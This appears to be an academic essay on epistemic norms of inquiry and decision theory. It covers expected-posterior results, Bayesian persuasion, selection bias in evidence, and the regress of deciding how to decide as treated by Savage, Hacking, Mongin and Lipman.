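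The obvious way to avoid the conflict is to classify the instrumental principle as practical rather than epistemic. Friedman replies that a norm for getting knowledge has a good claim to be epistemic, and that epistemology is parochial if it considers only the moment when a belief forms. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, nonetheless argues that norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. Cao, in *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, tries to dissolve the conflict by distinguishing norms that guide us in forming beliefs from norms for evaluating them.

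Thorstad denies that any norms of inquiry are epistemic, though he accepts that many of them are true and important. His main argument is that the usual reasons for thinking belief has its own special norms do not apply to inquiry. For example, someone can study the arguments about God's existence because she wants to go to heaven, but she cannot believe in God on that basis. Our judgements about inquiry also seem to follow the overall balance of reasons. If you are reading philosophy and see smoke outside the window, you should go and look, even if you would learn more by reading on. Defenders of pro tanto epistemic duties can accept this verdict, so the example does not refute them, but they need other evidence that there was an epistemic duty to be outweighed.

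Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* is about what makes inquiry rational. The Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024) describes the book's view as consequentialist and responsive to reasons. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, one result is that habits often seen as biases, such as staying close to one's first estimate, can be rational for people with little information and few chances to get more.

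Some views fall between the two camps. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* keeps Feldman and Conee's account of justified belief and adds a separate epistemic duty to acquire evidence. In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, McWilliams (2023) argues that evidentialists who accept duties to believe well must also accept duties to inquire, because on plausible views of what it takes to have evidence, believing well sometimes requires inquiry.

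For an evaluation-following agent, whether a norm depends on what she wants matters more than whether it is called epistemic. Friedman's principle applies only to someone who wants an answer, so it requires nothing of the agent that her own goals do not already support. The norms that Flores and Woodard propose would apply to her even if she had no interest in the question, so if such norms exist, she could follow her evaluation perfectly and still inquire badly.

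### Why an agent cannot expect a search to raise her confidence

Suppose that Ruth would like to be more confident that her disc is damaged, perhaps because she is tired of not knowing what is wrong with her. She cannot find a plan of investigation that she expects, on average, to make her more confident. Let h be any hypothesis, and let e stand for the total evidence that a plan might give her. If she will conditionalise on whatever she finds, her expected later probability for h is

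Σ_e P(e) P(h | e) = Σ_e P(h and e) = P(h)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, P(h | e) = P(h and e)/P(e). The second holds because exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will turn up, so together they cover every way in which h could be true. Her expected posterior, the average of her possible later probabilities weighted by how likely she thinks each is, therefore equals her prior. With the scan, she has a 0.48 chance of moving to 0.75 and a 0.52 chance of moving to 0.04/0.52:

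0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × (0.04/0.52) = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40

A cleverer stopping rule makes no difference. Suppose she plans to stop if the scan shows damage, and otherwise to have another one whose errors are independent of the first. This raises her chance of seeing damage at least once from 0.48 to 0.612. But if only the second scan shows damage, she has to weigh it against the first, and her probability is just 0.036/0.132, or about 0.27. If neither scan shows damage, it falls to about 0.01. The average is

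0.48 × 0.75 + 0.132 × 0.273 + 0.388 × 0.010 = 0.40

The result resembles Good's theorem but concerns beliefs rather than payoffs. Ruth can expect evidence to improve her decision even though she cannot expect it to move her belief in any particular direction.

It also depends on whose probabilities are used. Suppose Ruth's brother is 80% sure that her disc is damaged. He then gives the scan a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 chance of showing damage. He therefore expects her probability to rise from 0.4 to about 0.59, and he might urge her to have the scan for that reason. Alonso and Câmara study persuasion between people who start with different beliefs in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. In one of their examples, a politician wants to design an experiment that will make a bureaucrat work harder. If the two share a prior, no experiment helps her, given how the bureaucrat's effort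 depends on his expectations.

### Reaching a threshold more often than not

The average is fixed, but a plan can still affect how often the agent's probability reaches a given threshold. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she will convict if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she convicts.) The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he investigated.

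If he doesn't investigate, she always acquits. If he investigates so thoroughly that the truth is certain to come out, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The chance of an incriminating result is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the judge's probability of guilt after such a result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The other 40% of the time, the result clears the defendant and her probability falls to 0. The average is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but she now convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of such defendants are innocent.

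No honest investigation could do better. If the judge's probability reaches a threshold t with chance q, those cases contribute at least qt to its average after the investigation. That average must equal the prior p, so q can be at most p/t, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit because his investigation leaves the judge's probability at exactly 0.5 when it succeeds and at zero when it fails. If the judge needed a probability of 0.9 to convict, the prosecutor could succeed at most a third of the time.

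The prosecutor can gain by choosing the investigation because the verdict changes abruptly at a certain level of the judge's confidence. If his payoff rose in proportion to her confidence, every investigation would be worth the same to him on average, since her average confidence after any investigation equals her confidence before it.

The prosecutor's investigation always changes the judge's beliefs, but it has no value of information for her verdict. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's, she is right in all of the 40% of cases where she acquits and in half of the 60% where she convicts, which again makes 70%. A decisive investigation would have made her right every time.

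The prosecutor's plan would also fail if the judge's prior were slightly lower. At 0.29, the same incriminating result would raise her credence in guilt to only about 0.49, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies this kind of problem in a setting where an experienced judge knows the prior probability of guilt but an inexperienced prosecutor does not.

One person can play both parts. Suppose a scientist gives her theory a probability of 0.3 and can publish if it reaches 0.5. She can choose between a decisive test and a softer one that the theory is certain to pass if it is true and has a 3/7 chance of passing if it is false. The softer test gives her a 60% chance of publishing instead of 30%. If she cares enough about publishing, she will rank it first. She then runs it, conditionalises on the result and reports everything.

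Feldman and Conee would count her belief as justified, because her evidence supports a probability of exactly 0.5. They can still say that the decisive test would have been a better way to pursue the truth. Someone who accepts epistemic duties to gather evidence might say that she broke one by choosing the softer test. Her choice changed which evidence she was likely to get, but neither side needs to say that it changed what a pass on the softer test supports.

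### When the selection is itself evidence

The scientist knows how she got her result and takes this into account when she interprets it. This step is easy to leave out. Flores and Woodard describe a case, originally from Hughes, in which a man called Levi fears that his teammates don't like him. Without realising it, he seeks out evidence that they do and avoids evidence that they don't.

Suppose Levi starts out thinking it equally likely that they like him and that they don't. If they like him, each remark they make to him has a 70% chance of being friendly, and if they don't, a 40% chance. He goes back over ten remarks until he has found three friendly ones, and the others leave no impression on him. If he treats these three as a random sample, his probability that his teammates like him rises to

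0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.4³) = 0.343/0.407 = 0.84

But his search was very likely to turn up three friendly remarks in either case. The chance that ten remarks include at least three friendly ones is 0.998 if his teammates like him and 0.833 if they don't. He has learned only that there were at least three, which should raise his probability that they like him to just 0.998/(0.998 + 0.833), or about 0.55.

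An agent can use the expected-posterior result to catch this mistake in advance. Levi's search has about a 92% chance of succeeding, and if he takes the remarks at face value, success will raise his probability from 0.5 to 0.84. His expected posterior is then at least 0.77. But no search can raise the expected posterior above the prior for someone who conditionalises on everything he learns. So if an agent can predict that a search will, on average, make her more confident, she can infer that she will misread the results. If Levi read his correctly, the 92% chance of rising to 0.55 would balance the 8% chance of falling to about 0.01.

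It isn't always necessary to take the selection into account. The probability of finding evidence e, if hypothesis h is true, is

P(e is true | h) × P(the search finds e | e is true, and h)

If the second factor is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels out when the hypotheses are compared, and the agent can treat e as if they hadn't chosen to gather it. This is true of Ruth's scan, because she will see the result whatever it is. Her motives don't matter in themselves, so she should draw the same conclusion from the scan even if she booked it only because she hoped for a particular answer.

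In Levi's case, the second factor does depend on whether his teammates like him. If they dislike him, there are fewer friendly remarks to find, so he is more likely to end up with any particular three of them. This cancels most of the support those three remarks would otherwise give.

The judge would face the same problem if the prosecutor could hide results. Suppose he can run his investigation three times, with independent errors, and show her one incriminating result if he gets any. An innocent defendant has a 1 − (4/7)³ = 0.81 chance of being incriminated at least once. If the judge knows this, an incriminating result should raise her probability of guilt only to about 0.35, and she will acquit. If she thinks there was only one investigation, she will convict about 87% of the time. That conviction rate is higher than any honest investigation could achieve, and the prosecutor gets it only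 because she is mistaken about how the evidence reached her.

An evidentialist can accept all of these calculations. If Levi knows how he searched, that knowledge is part of his evidence, and his total evidence doesn't support a probability of 0.84. The original case is harder, because he has no idea that his search was one-sided. If nothing in his evidence points to the bias, he seems to be in the same position as the physicist who never heard the objection. Feldman and Conee would then have to say that his confidence may be justified and that any fault lies in his conduct or character. Flores and Woodard can agree with them about the belief and still hold that he broke an epistemic norm in the way he searched. Neither verdict helps Levi decide what to look at next. He sees no value in checking for a bias he doesn't suspect, just as Ruth sees none in checking for a tumour she has ruled out.

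## How the regress of deciding how to decide arises

Ranking inquiries takes work. Anyone who wants to know that Ruth's scan is worth 13.2, or that Test Y beats Test X, has to do some sums, and a real agent could spend that time on something else. So she must also decide how much thinking to do, and making that decision takes more thinking, which also uses up time.

Leonard Savage wrote in 1954, in a passage that Icard quotes, that it would be more realistic to treat calculation "as itself an act on which the person must decide". He had not explored the idea carefully, but he suspected that any attempt to formalize it would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

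### A bet on a digit of π

In 1967 Savage gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. He was inclined to believe it couldn't, but was unable to demonstrate this.

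Icard finds two problems here. The first is that the standard laws of probability require an agent to be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what she knows. They require this because they give every logical truth a probability of 1, including every truth about the digits of π. The second problem is how an agent who isn't logically omniscient should spend her time. A model could describe exactly what the bettor doesn't know without specifying how long she should spend finding out.

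The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. He called the problem about π "entirely general" and proposed treating a calculation as a kind of experiment. The bettor doesn't know the result of a calculation until she has done it, just as Ruth doesn't know what her scan will show. So she can give each possible answer a probability and value the calculation as she would value a test. Suppose the right digit wins 20 and she thinks all ten digits equally likely. A guess is then worth 2, and computing the digit first would guarantee her 20, a gain of 18. The value of a computation is the expected gain in the quality of her decision minus the computation's cost. If computing the digit costs 5, its value is 13 and she should do it. If it costs 30, its value is −12 and she should guess.

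To allow this, the theory has to let her assign a probability of 1/10 to each of ten claims, even though nine are mathematically impossible. Icard notes that people often credit Hacking with first suggesting that a model of such an agent should include impossible worlds, such as one in which the digit is 3 when it is actually 7.

Hacking did not think the regress was a paradox. He considered a scientist whose model is too complicated to solve quickly. An exact solution might take the computer a week, and an estimate from random samples a few hours. The scientist spends ten minutes with a pencil working out which method to use, and he can ignore those ten minutes. On this view, we can count the time and effort spent on as many levels of thinking about thinking as we like, provided we ignore the time and effort spent on the last one.

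Icard agrees about the scientist, who has only one extra level to consider and can do so with little effort. But he sees no reason to assume that the last level will always take so little effort that it can be ignored.

### A ranking that costs more than it gains

In the earlier example with two tests, the effort required at the last level is too large to ignore. Test X has a net gain of 5 and Test Y has 8. An agent who picks one of them by tossing a coin expects a net gain of 6.5. If she ranks them first, she runs Y and gets 8, so the ranking is worth only 1.5 to her. If the effort of ranking reduces her gain by 2, she ends up with 6 and would have done better to toss the coin.

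But she can't find out that the ranking isn't worth 2 until she has already spent the 2. The figure of 1.5 is half the difference between the net gains of 8 and 5, so she needs both gains to calculate it, and once she has both, she has ranked the tests.

Icard shows that three natural claims about such cases can't all be true: we can always consult decision theory to settle what to do, consulting it is a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends not deliberating at all. For example, a driver heading at top speed towards a fork should pick a road without weighing up the traffic. Icard rejects the first claim. The driver who swerves left at once may be doing what the theory recommends, but he can't have consulted it first.

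The agent with the two tests might get by with an estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the net gains of two such tests differ by 3 and a 1/4 chance that they differ by 13, but has no idea which test is better. A ranking is worth half the difference, so it gains her 1.5 or 6.5 over the coin toss. On average that is

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 2.75

which exceeds the cost of 2 by 0.75. So she should rank them, unless she can first check how far apart they are. If she could, she would rank them only when the difference was large, and her average gain would be 0.25 × (6.5 − 2) = 1.125. The check is therefore worth making if it costs less than 1.125 − 0.75 = 0.375. Yet working this out took another calculation, and we can ask whether that one was worth its cost.

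The sums at stake have become smaller at each step. If they keep shrinking and thinking doesn't take less effort, she will soon reach a level where further thinking isn't worth it. She would be right to stop there, but she would have to do so without having worked out that stopping was justified.

### Regresses of acts, of costs and of norms

Philosophers and economists have described several regresses of deciding how to decide. They have different causes, and an answer to one may not help with another.

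The best-known regress is that of mental acts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because an earlier inner act of planning guided it. Planning can also be shrewd or silly, so on this view shrewd planning would need earlier shrewd planning, and so on. Ryle concluded that the view was absurd.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite series is not enough to refute a theory. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. Nobody thinks this makes the assumption absurd, and common knowledge has an equivalent definition that doesn't mention infinity. The requirement that each act of planning actually take place before the next would make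 Ryle's regress vicious, because the series would then have no first member. Even that is not strictly impossible, since infinitely many acts could fit into two minutes if the last took one minute, the one before it half a minute, and so on. But if each act takes at least a tenth of a second, no one could ever have done anything intelligent.

One way to avoid the regress is to deny that every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) defends this with the example of Suzy, whose friend Billy asks whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but parties that Jack attends usually go badly. Suzy thinks for a minute, remembers that Jack is in Ohio, and says yes. It was clever of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to consider whether aliens might invade. But she can't have begun by deciding to start with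 Jack, because that decision would then have been her first step.

The philosopher Jason Stanley grants that we can bring knowledge to mind well or badly, but says that this happens automatically and so is neither intelligent nor stupid. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* replies with an example from Angela Smith. Forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic in the same sense, yet we blame people for it. Starting a deliberation well also takes more than knowing what is relevant. Alice knows that the money she has already spent on video equipment is no reason to keep it, but she lacks the skill to stop thinking about that money while she decides whether to replace the equipment.

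If this is right, a person's first step in an inquiry can be good even if no earlier decision produced it. It may also be the step she would have ranked first. She would then be doing the rational thing, but her evaluation would not have caused her to do it, as with the patient whose clinic booked her scan automatically.

The regress of decision costs doesn't depend on any earlier mental act. According to Mongin, the economist Sidney Winter was the first to raise it in discussing bounded rationality, writing in 1975 of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost". Suzy's habit of checking whether Jack will be there takes her a minute each time. We can ask whether another habit would serve her better, and whether finding a better one would be worth the effort, even if she never asks either question. This regress would be vicious if no way of deciding remained the best once its own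 cost was included.

The regress of norms can arise even if thinking is free. Remember the ticket holder who could take a sure $1,000 or a gamble. By expected utility the gamble is worth $1,090, so she should take it. By the risk-weighted rule it is worth $990.10, so she should refuse. Suppose she is 60% confident that the risk-weighted rule is the right one. She might follow the rule she finds more likely, and refuse. Or she might average the two values according to her confidence in each rule, which gives

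0.4 × 1,090 + 0.6 × 990.10 = 1,030

and so take the gamble. If she isn't sure which of these methods to use, she needs another rule for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that one too. An unlimited ability to calculate would not help, since she has already done all the arithmetic.

This regress would be vicious if a choice were rational only when the agent had a justified rule for making it, and each rule needed a further rule to justify it. It would be harmless if all the candidate rules above some level recommended the same act. It would also stop if one of the norms applied to the agent regardless of what she believed about it. An evaluation-following agent is also vulnerable to the regress, because she may have no ranking to follow if she can't settle on a rule for ranking the gamble and the $1,000.

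### Mongin's firm

Mongin uses a simple model of a firm to make the regress of decision costs precise. He adapted the model from a more abstract framework that he and the economist Bernard Walliser had published in 1988. He challenges the assumption that someone who optimises, always choosing the option with the highest value, is at least being rational.

The firm's only input is labour, and it has to decide how much to produce. Let e be the wage, d a level of output, and U(e, d) the profit from producing d at wage e. A level-1 rule, r₁, assigns an output to every wage. The best such rule, r₁*, picks the most profitable output at each wage:

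U(e, r₁*(e)) = max_d U(e, d)

So far this is ordinary optimisation. But the firm employs programmers to work out its output, and it pays them the same wage as everyone else. Using a rule therefore has a cost, C₁(e, r₁), which the first calculation left out. To include it, the firm needs a level-2 rule, r₂, which assigns a level-1 rule to every wage. The best one, r₂*, picks at each wage the level-1 rule with the highest value of

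U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁)

Finding r₂* also takes programming, and the level-2 calculation doesn't include the cost of that programming, C₂. The firm therefore needs a level-3 rule that assigns a level-2 rule to every wage. The hierarchy continues in this way, and the calculation at every level leaves out its own cost.

Mongin calls such a regress harmless if it converges and vicious if it doesn't. It converges if the recommended decision stays the same from some level on. Whether it converges depends on the costs. He assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more to use if it has more distinct outputs, so a constant rule, which gives the same answer at every wage, is the cheapest kind.

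A small example shows what happens. Let the wage be either 2 or 6 an hour, and let the firm choose between a large and a small output. Before it pays its programmers, its profits are:

| | Wage 2 | Wage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Large output | 100 | 20 |
| Small output | 70 | 50 |

So r₁* is to produce the large output when the wage is low and the small one when it is high. Suppose a constant rule takes one hour of programming and a rule with two outputs takes three. After paying the programmers, the firm makes:

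| Level-1 rule | Wage 2 | Wage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁* (large at 2, small at 6) | 94 | 32 |
| Always large | 98 | 14 |
| Always small | 68 | 44 |

At a wage of 2, "always large" now beats r₁*, and at a wage of 6, "always small" does. The level-2 rule r₂* therefore adopts "always large" when the wage is low and "always small" when it is high. It never adopts r₁*, although r₁* was the best rule at level 1.

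But r₂* also has two outputs, the rules "always large" and "always small". By the same assumption about costs, a constant level-2 rule would be cheaper. The firm would do better to use the rule "adopt 'always large' whatever the wage" at a wage of 2, and "adopt 'always small' whatever the wage" at a wage of 6. These choices make up r₃*, which again has two outputs, so the firm replaces it at level 4.

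Mongin's proof generalises this. Suppose r₁* isn't constant, and take any wage e. The constant rule that always gives the output r₁*(e) earns the same revenue at that wage and costs less, so r₂*(e) is that constant rule rather than r₁*. Since the output of r₁* varies with the wage, so does the constant rule that r₂* selects. This means r₂* isn't constant either, and the same argument applies to it. The series therefore never converges at any wage. The exception is a firm whose best output is the same at every wage, because its r₁* is already constant and the argument gives no reason to replace it.

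The savings at each level are smaller than they appear. The rule "always large" costs little to apply, but it is a good rule only when the wage is low, so someone has to check the wage before choosing it. At level 2, the firm checks the wage without counting the cost of doing so. When it counts that cost at level 3, it moves the checking up a level again. Mongin points out that this result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and that the regress would be quite different if the wage affected costs at only some levels.

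### Whether the firm ever does anything different

Throughout the regress, the firm in the example produces the large output at a wage of 2 and the small output at a wage of 6, and only the rule that leads it to these outputs changes. The regress fails to converge only because Mongin applies the definition of convergence to rules. It would converge at once if the definition applied to outputs instead.

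This may explain why Thorstad cites Mongin's paper in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. He first credits it with a proof that decisions at all the higher levels lead to the same act. Elsewhere he says that, according to Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent's procedure is constant, and such a procedure would usually be irrational because it would ignore the evidence. In the firm's case, the act is the same at every level although no rule survives.

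The proof also needs more than the assumption that rules with more outputs cost more. It needs different constant rules to cost about the same, which is presumably part of what "other things being equal" covers. Suppose instead that a small output is hard to plan. "Always large" still takes one hour of programming, but "always small" takes ten and r₁* takes eleven. The rule with more outputs still costs more than either constant rule. Now "always large" is best at both wages:

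| Level-1 rule | Wage 2 | Wage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁* (large at 2, small at 6) | 78 | −16 |
| Always large | 98 | 14 |
| Always small | 50 | −10 |

This time, counting the cost of planning leads the firm to produce the large output at a wage of 6 instead of the small one. But r₂* now selects "always large" at both wages, so it is constant. If all constant rules within each higher level cost the same, the firm has no reason to replace it, and the series converges even though r₁* wasn't constant.

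So a regress can go on forever without affecting what an agent does, and a regress that does affect what she does can end after one step. If she only wants to know what to do, it may not matter that the rules fail to converge. It matters more if she also wants to know how much effort to put into deciding, because each rule in the series looks best only when the effort of using it is left out.

Mongin accepts that the action can change in general, and the two tests are a clear example. If the agent ignores the cost of ranking them, she should run Y. If she includes it, she should toss a coin, and half the time she will run X.

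### Reflective coherence

Mongin's objection to optimisation rests on a condition he calls reflective coherence. A principle of decision is reflectively coherent in a given case if it leads the agent to the same conclusion whether she applies it only to outside circumstances, such as wages and profits, or also to the way she applied it to those circumstances.

He supports the condition by comparing it with a principle in ethics, that we shouldn't pursue an end by means that undermine it. Killing intolerant people to create a tolerant society would violate this principle. Similarly, he thinks that if optimising would imply that an agent shouldn't have optimised, she has a good reason to give it up in that case.

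By this standard, someone who ranks the two tests at a cost of 2 is optimising incoherently. Whether the firm in the first example is doing so depends on what counts as a conclusion. The firm changes its conclusion about which rule to use at every level, but not its conclusion about what to produce. Mongin would call it incoherent. That seems harsh, since the firm makes the right amount at every wage, unless the objection is only to how much it spends on programmers.

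Mongin considers three replies on behalf of optimisation. The bluntest is that reflective coherence is irrelevant. Many economists would say this because they use optimisation to predict what people do, and a model can predict well even if the people it describes couldn't justify their methods. Mongin grants that coherence may not matter for prediction, but he is asking whether it is rational to optimise, and he doesn't see how anyone could answer that without asking whether optimising meets its own standard of rationality. Herbert Simon never discussed the regress, and Mongin thinks this was because Simon mainly wanted to describe how people decide.

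Another reply is that coherence matters but we can't establish whether optimisation has it. People think about their thinking for only a few levels, and beyond that they can't define the rules they would be choosing between, let alone the costs. Mongin answers that nobody need go through the levels as stages, and that even if someone did, they could get through infinitely many in a finite time if each was quick enough. This second point is weak, because the levels get harder. With two wages and two outputs, the firm has 4 rules to choose from at level 1, 16 at level 2, 256 at level 3 and 65,536 at level 4. Thorstad likewise notes that the cost of solving these problems rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits of going further soon diminish.

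Mongin has a better answer to economists who say that people optimise up to some level and no further. If they mean that people stop optimising there, then people are not optimisers, and the theory isn't a theory of optimisation. If they mean that people go on optimising at higher levels without realising it, then the economists must assume that there are costs at those levels and deal with the regress on their subjects' behalf. This argument works against an economist who wants people to be optimisers at every level. But someone who thinks that people optimise a little and then rely on habit can accept the first option.

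The last reply is that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so the regress can't count against optimisation in particular. Mongin finds this a poor defence, since it would show only that optimisation is as unjustified as its rivals. He also thinks the premise is false. A firm could optimise up to some level and automatically keep the same rule at every level above that, so its series of rules would converge by design.

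He admits that such a routine might be grossly inefficient. The agent with the two tests would be following one if she always ranked tests before running them and never asked whether ranking was worthwhile. She would be reflectively coherent, but if ranking always cost 2 and gained her 1.5, she would end up 0.5 worse off each time than someone who tossed a coin. So reflective coherence isn't enough for deciding well.

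Mongin claims only to have made a case that optimising is sometimes irrational, not to have proved that it always is. He describes his argument as dialectical, and says it works if the burden of proof lies with those who think optimising is enough to make a choice rational. They could answer it by showing that the hierarchy has a limit that includes all the levels, as the economist Barton Lipman tried to do in 1991, or that an agent can rationally stop partway up.

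## Answers that complete the hierarchy of decisions

One way to end the regress is to build a single set of options that includes every way of thinking about which option to take. If such a set exists, there is no higher level from which to question a choice made within it. Lipman (1991) proves in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that such a set exists.

Lipman's example is an agent who can take either $100 for sure or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, and its digits settle whether it is prime, but he can't tell by looking. Lipman therefore treats him as uncertain between two states, one of which is mathematically impossible, much as Hacking did with the digits of π. Thinking is then a way of ruling out impossible states.

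### Options for choosing among options

Suppose the agent values money at face value and thinks there is a 0.6 chance the number is prime. The second payment is worth 0.4 × $200 = $80 to him, so he would take the $100 if he had to choose at once. These two actions make up level 0.

Level 1 adds procedures for choosing between them. A procedure starts with either an action or a computation, and it specifies what to do next for each possible result of a computation. For example, he could test whether the number is prime and then take the better payment. This is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140, before subtracting the time and effort of the test. He values that time and effort at 10 if his calculator can do the test and 90 if he has to work by hand. He thinks these equally likely, so the procedure is worth 140 − 50 = 90, and he still prefers to take the $100.

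His uncertainty about the calculator didn't matter until testing became an option. Level 2 adds procedures for investigating it, such as reading the calculator's manual. He would then run the test if the calculator can do it, and otherwise take the $100. This plan is worth 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 = 115, or 110 if he expects reading the manual to cost him 5, which is still more than the $100. But he may not know how long the manual is, so level 3 adds ways of finding that out.

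| Level | Options added | Worth to him | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100, or take the second payment | 100, or 80 | Whether the number is prime |
| 1 | Test the number, then choose | 90 | Whether the calculator can do the test |
| 2 | Read the manual, then decide whether to test | 110 | How long the manual is |

Each level keeps all the earlier options, and Lipman requires that adding new ones doesn't change how good the old ones seem. But in Mongin's firm, each level replaces the rule chosen at the level below. A growing set of options can eventually become complete even if the agent's favourite keeps changing along the way.

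The set Lipman wants is a fixed point. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U) be everything he could do given uncertainty U, including investigating it. Then O is a fixed point if

O = D(U(O))

This is easy to achieve for an agent who is never uncertain or who cannot reduce his uncertainty. Lipman shows that it is also possible for agents between these extremes.

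### Why the finite levels can fall short

The obvious candidate, the set of all options from levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, can leave out some of the agent's options. The finite levels cover his uncertainty about everything that is in the set, because each option in it first appears at one of those levels.

An option that first appears at level n can investigate only the uncertainty from levels below n. A procedure could do one computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about level 1, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, although every computation in it is available to the agent.

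Such a procedure can finish. For example, it could start with a computation whose result might be any whole number n, then do one computation about the uncertainty at level n, and then act. This one always finishes after two computations, but no finite level contains every computation it might need.

We can add the missing procedures at a further level after all the finite ones. These procedures bring new uncertainty, so the series continues. Mathematicians number such levels with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The next ordinal after all of those is ω + ω. Both ω and ω + ω are limit ordinals, meaning that no ordinal comes immediately before them.

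Whether the options gathered below a limit are complete depends on the limit's cofinality, the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that eventually exceeds every ordinal below the limit. Both ω and ω + ω have cofinality ω, because an ordinary endless list is enough for each. Extending the series to ω + ω therefore leaves the options incomplete for the same reason as before, since a procedure could draw one computation from each of levels ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on.

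A collection is countable if we can arrange it in a list with a first member, a second, a third and so on. The first uncountable ordinal, ω₁, comes after every ordinal that has only countably many ordinals below it. It is harder to approach because any list of ordinals below ω₁ has an upper bound that is also below ω₁.

This is enough to complete the series in many cases. Suppose the agent could write the result of any computation as a finite string of letters and digits, and that no computation draws on more than countably many levels. A procedure can branch after every result, but it reaches each of its computations after finitely many steps, so it contains only countably many of them. The levels they draw on therefore have an upper bound below ω₁, so the procedure has already appeared by level ω₁. The series is then complete at ω₁, and higher levels add no options.

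Lipman's theorem covers the general case. A history is a sequence of computations and results that a procedure might produce. The options below a limit ordinal are complete if the ordinal's cofinality is greater than both the number of histories any one procedure can produce and the number of levels any one computation can draw on. Both numbers have upper bounds, and there are ordinals with cofinality as large as we like, so some limit ordinal always meets this condition.

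Lipman needs a restriction such as the cap on what a single computation can draw on, although that cap may be infinite. If every yes-or-no question about the states counted as a computation, there would be 8 questions about 3 states and 2ⁿ about n states. Infinite sets also have more such questions than members, so no set of states could be as large as the set of options for investigating it.

### When the finite levels are enough

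The finite levels are enough if each procedure has a limit on its number of steps, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each computation draws on finitely many levels. For example, a procedure that asks at most three yes-or-no questions in a row contains at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different questions, however it branches. Together, those questions draw on finitely many levels, so one of these levels is the highest, and the procedure appears at the next level up. The two-step procedure shows that a limit on steps alone is not enough.

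These assumptions look reasonable for someone with an hour to decide. Lipman accepts a limit on the number of steps if the agent has a deadline and every computation takes at least some minimum time. Without a deadline, he finds the limit artificial because there is usually time for one more computation.

Lipman rejects two other shortcuts. The first is to assume that no new uncertainty appears after some finite level, which would remove the limits on the agent's rationality from that level up. The second is to value an endless procedure by the limit, as n grows, of the value of following it for n steps and then acting. He sees no reason why an agent must value procedures this way. Skyrms's agent who keeps waiting for free information illustrates the problem, since waiting a day longer before acting may always look better, while never acting is worthless.

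### Consistent models and justified choices

The theorem gives a set of options but doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. Lipman adds the assumption that the agent takes whichever option seems best to him, which makes him an evaluation-following agent. Lipman thinks a theorist has to assume this, because only whim could explain why someone who sees one option as best would take another, and no theory can predict whims. The idealised agent doesn't suffer from weakness of will, which might otherwise explain such a choice.

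The theorem alone doesn't justify this assumption, because an infinite set of options may have no best member. If each further step of thought used no resources and brought the agent closer to 140 without ever reaching it, then for every procedure there would be a better one. The danger is much smaller if every step does use resources.

Even at the fixed point, some of the agent's uncertainty remains. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure. The agent can ask a friend how long the manual is before he reads it, but he can't find out how long asking the friend will take by asking. At some point he has to begin an investigation without first confirming that it will be worth the trouble.

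The agent doesn't have to work through the series of levels himself. Lipman says the modeller does this, to describe the agent's options and how they seem to him. Mongin distinguishes whether an agent should optimise from whether a theorist can coherently describe him as optimising. Lipman's theorem is mainly an answer to the second question.

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, makes this separation even sharper. He starts from the agent's preferences and infers which impossible states to include. Suppose a box's contents depend on a remote digit of a square root, and the box in fact contains $200. If someone takes $100 instead of the box, we can infer that he thinks the box might be empty. Critics of such models complain that choosing the best way to think is harder than the problem the agent couldn't solve. Lipman replies that the complaint is moot, since the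 complicated calculation only represents whatever the agent manages to do.

A description of this kind can be consistent without making the choice a good one. Suppose the agent with the 500-digit number misread a magazine article and thinks testing the number would take a year, when his phone could do it in seconds. He takes the $100. His options have a fixed point, just as a better-informed person's do, and he picks the option that seems best to him.

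Lipman doesn't claim to explain where such perceptions come from, which he calls an important and difficult problem. They can depend on how the options are presented. In one of his examples, an agent has 45,000 strategies, and the second is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this if the two are listed next to each other, but might miss it if the better one were in row 20,000.

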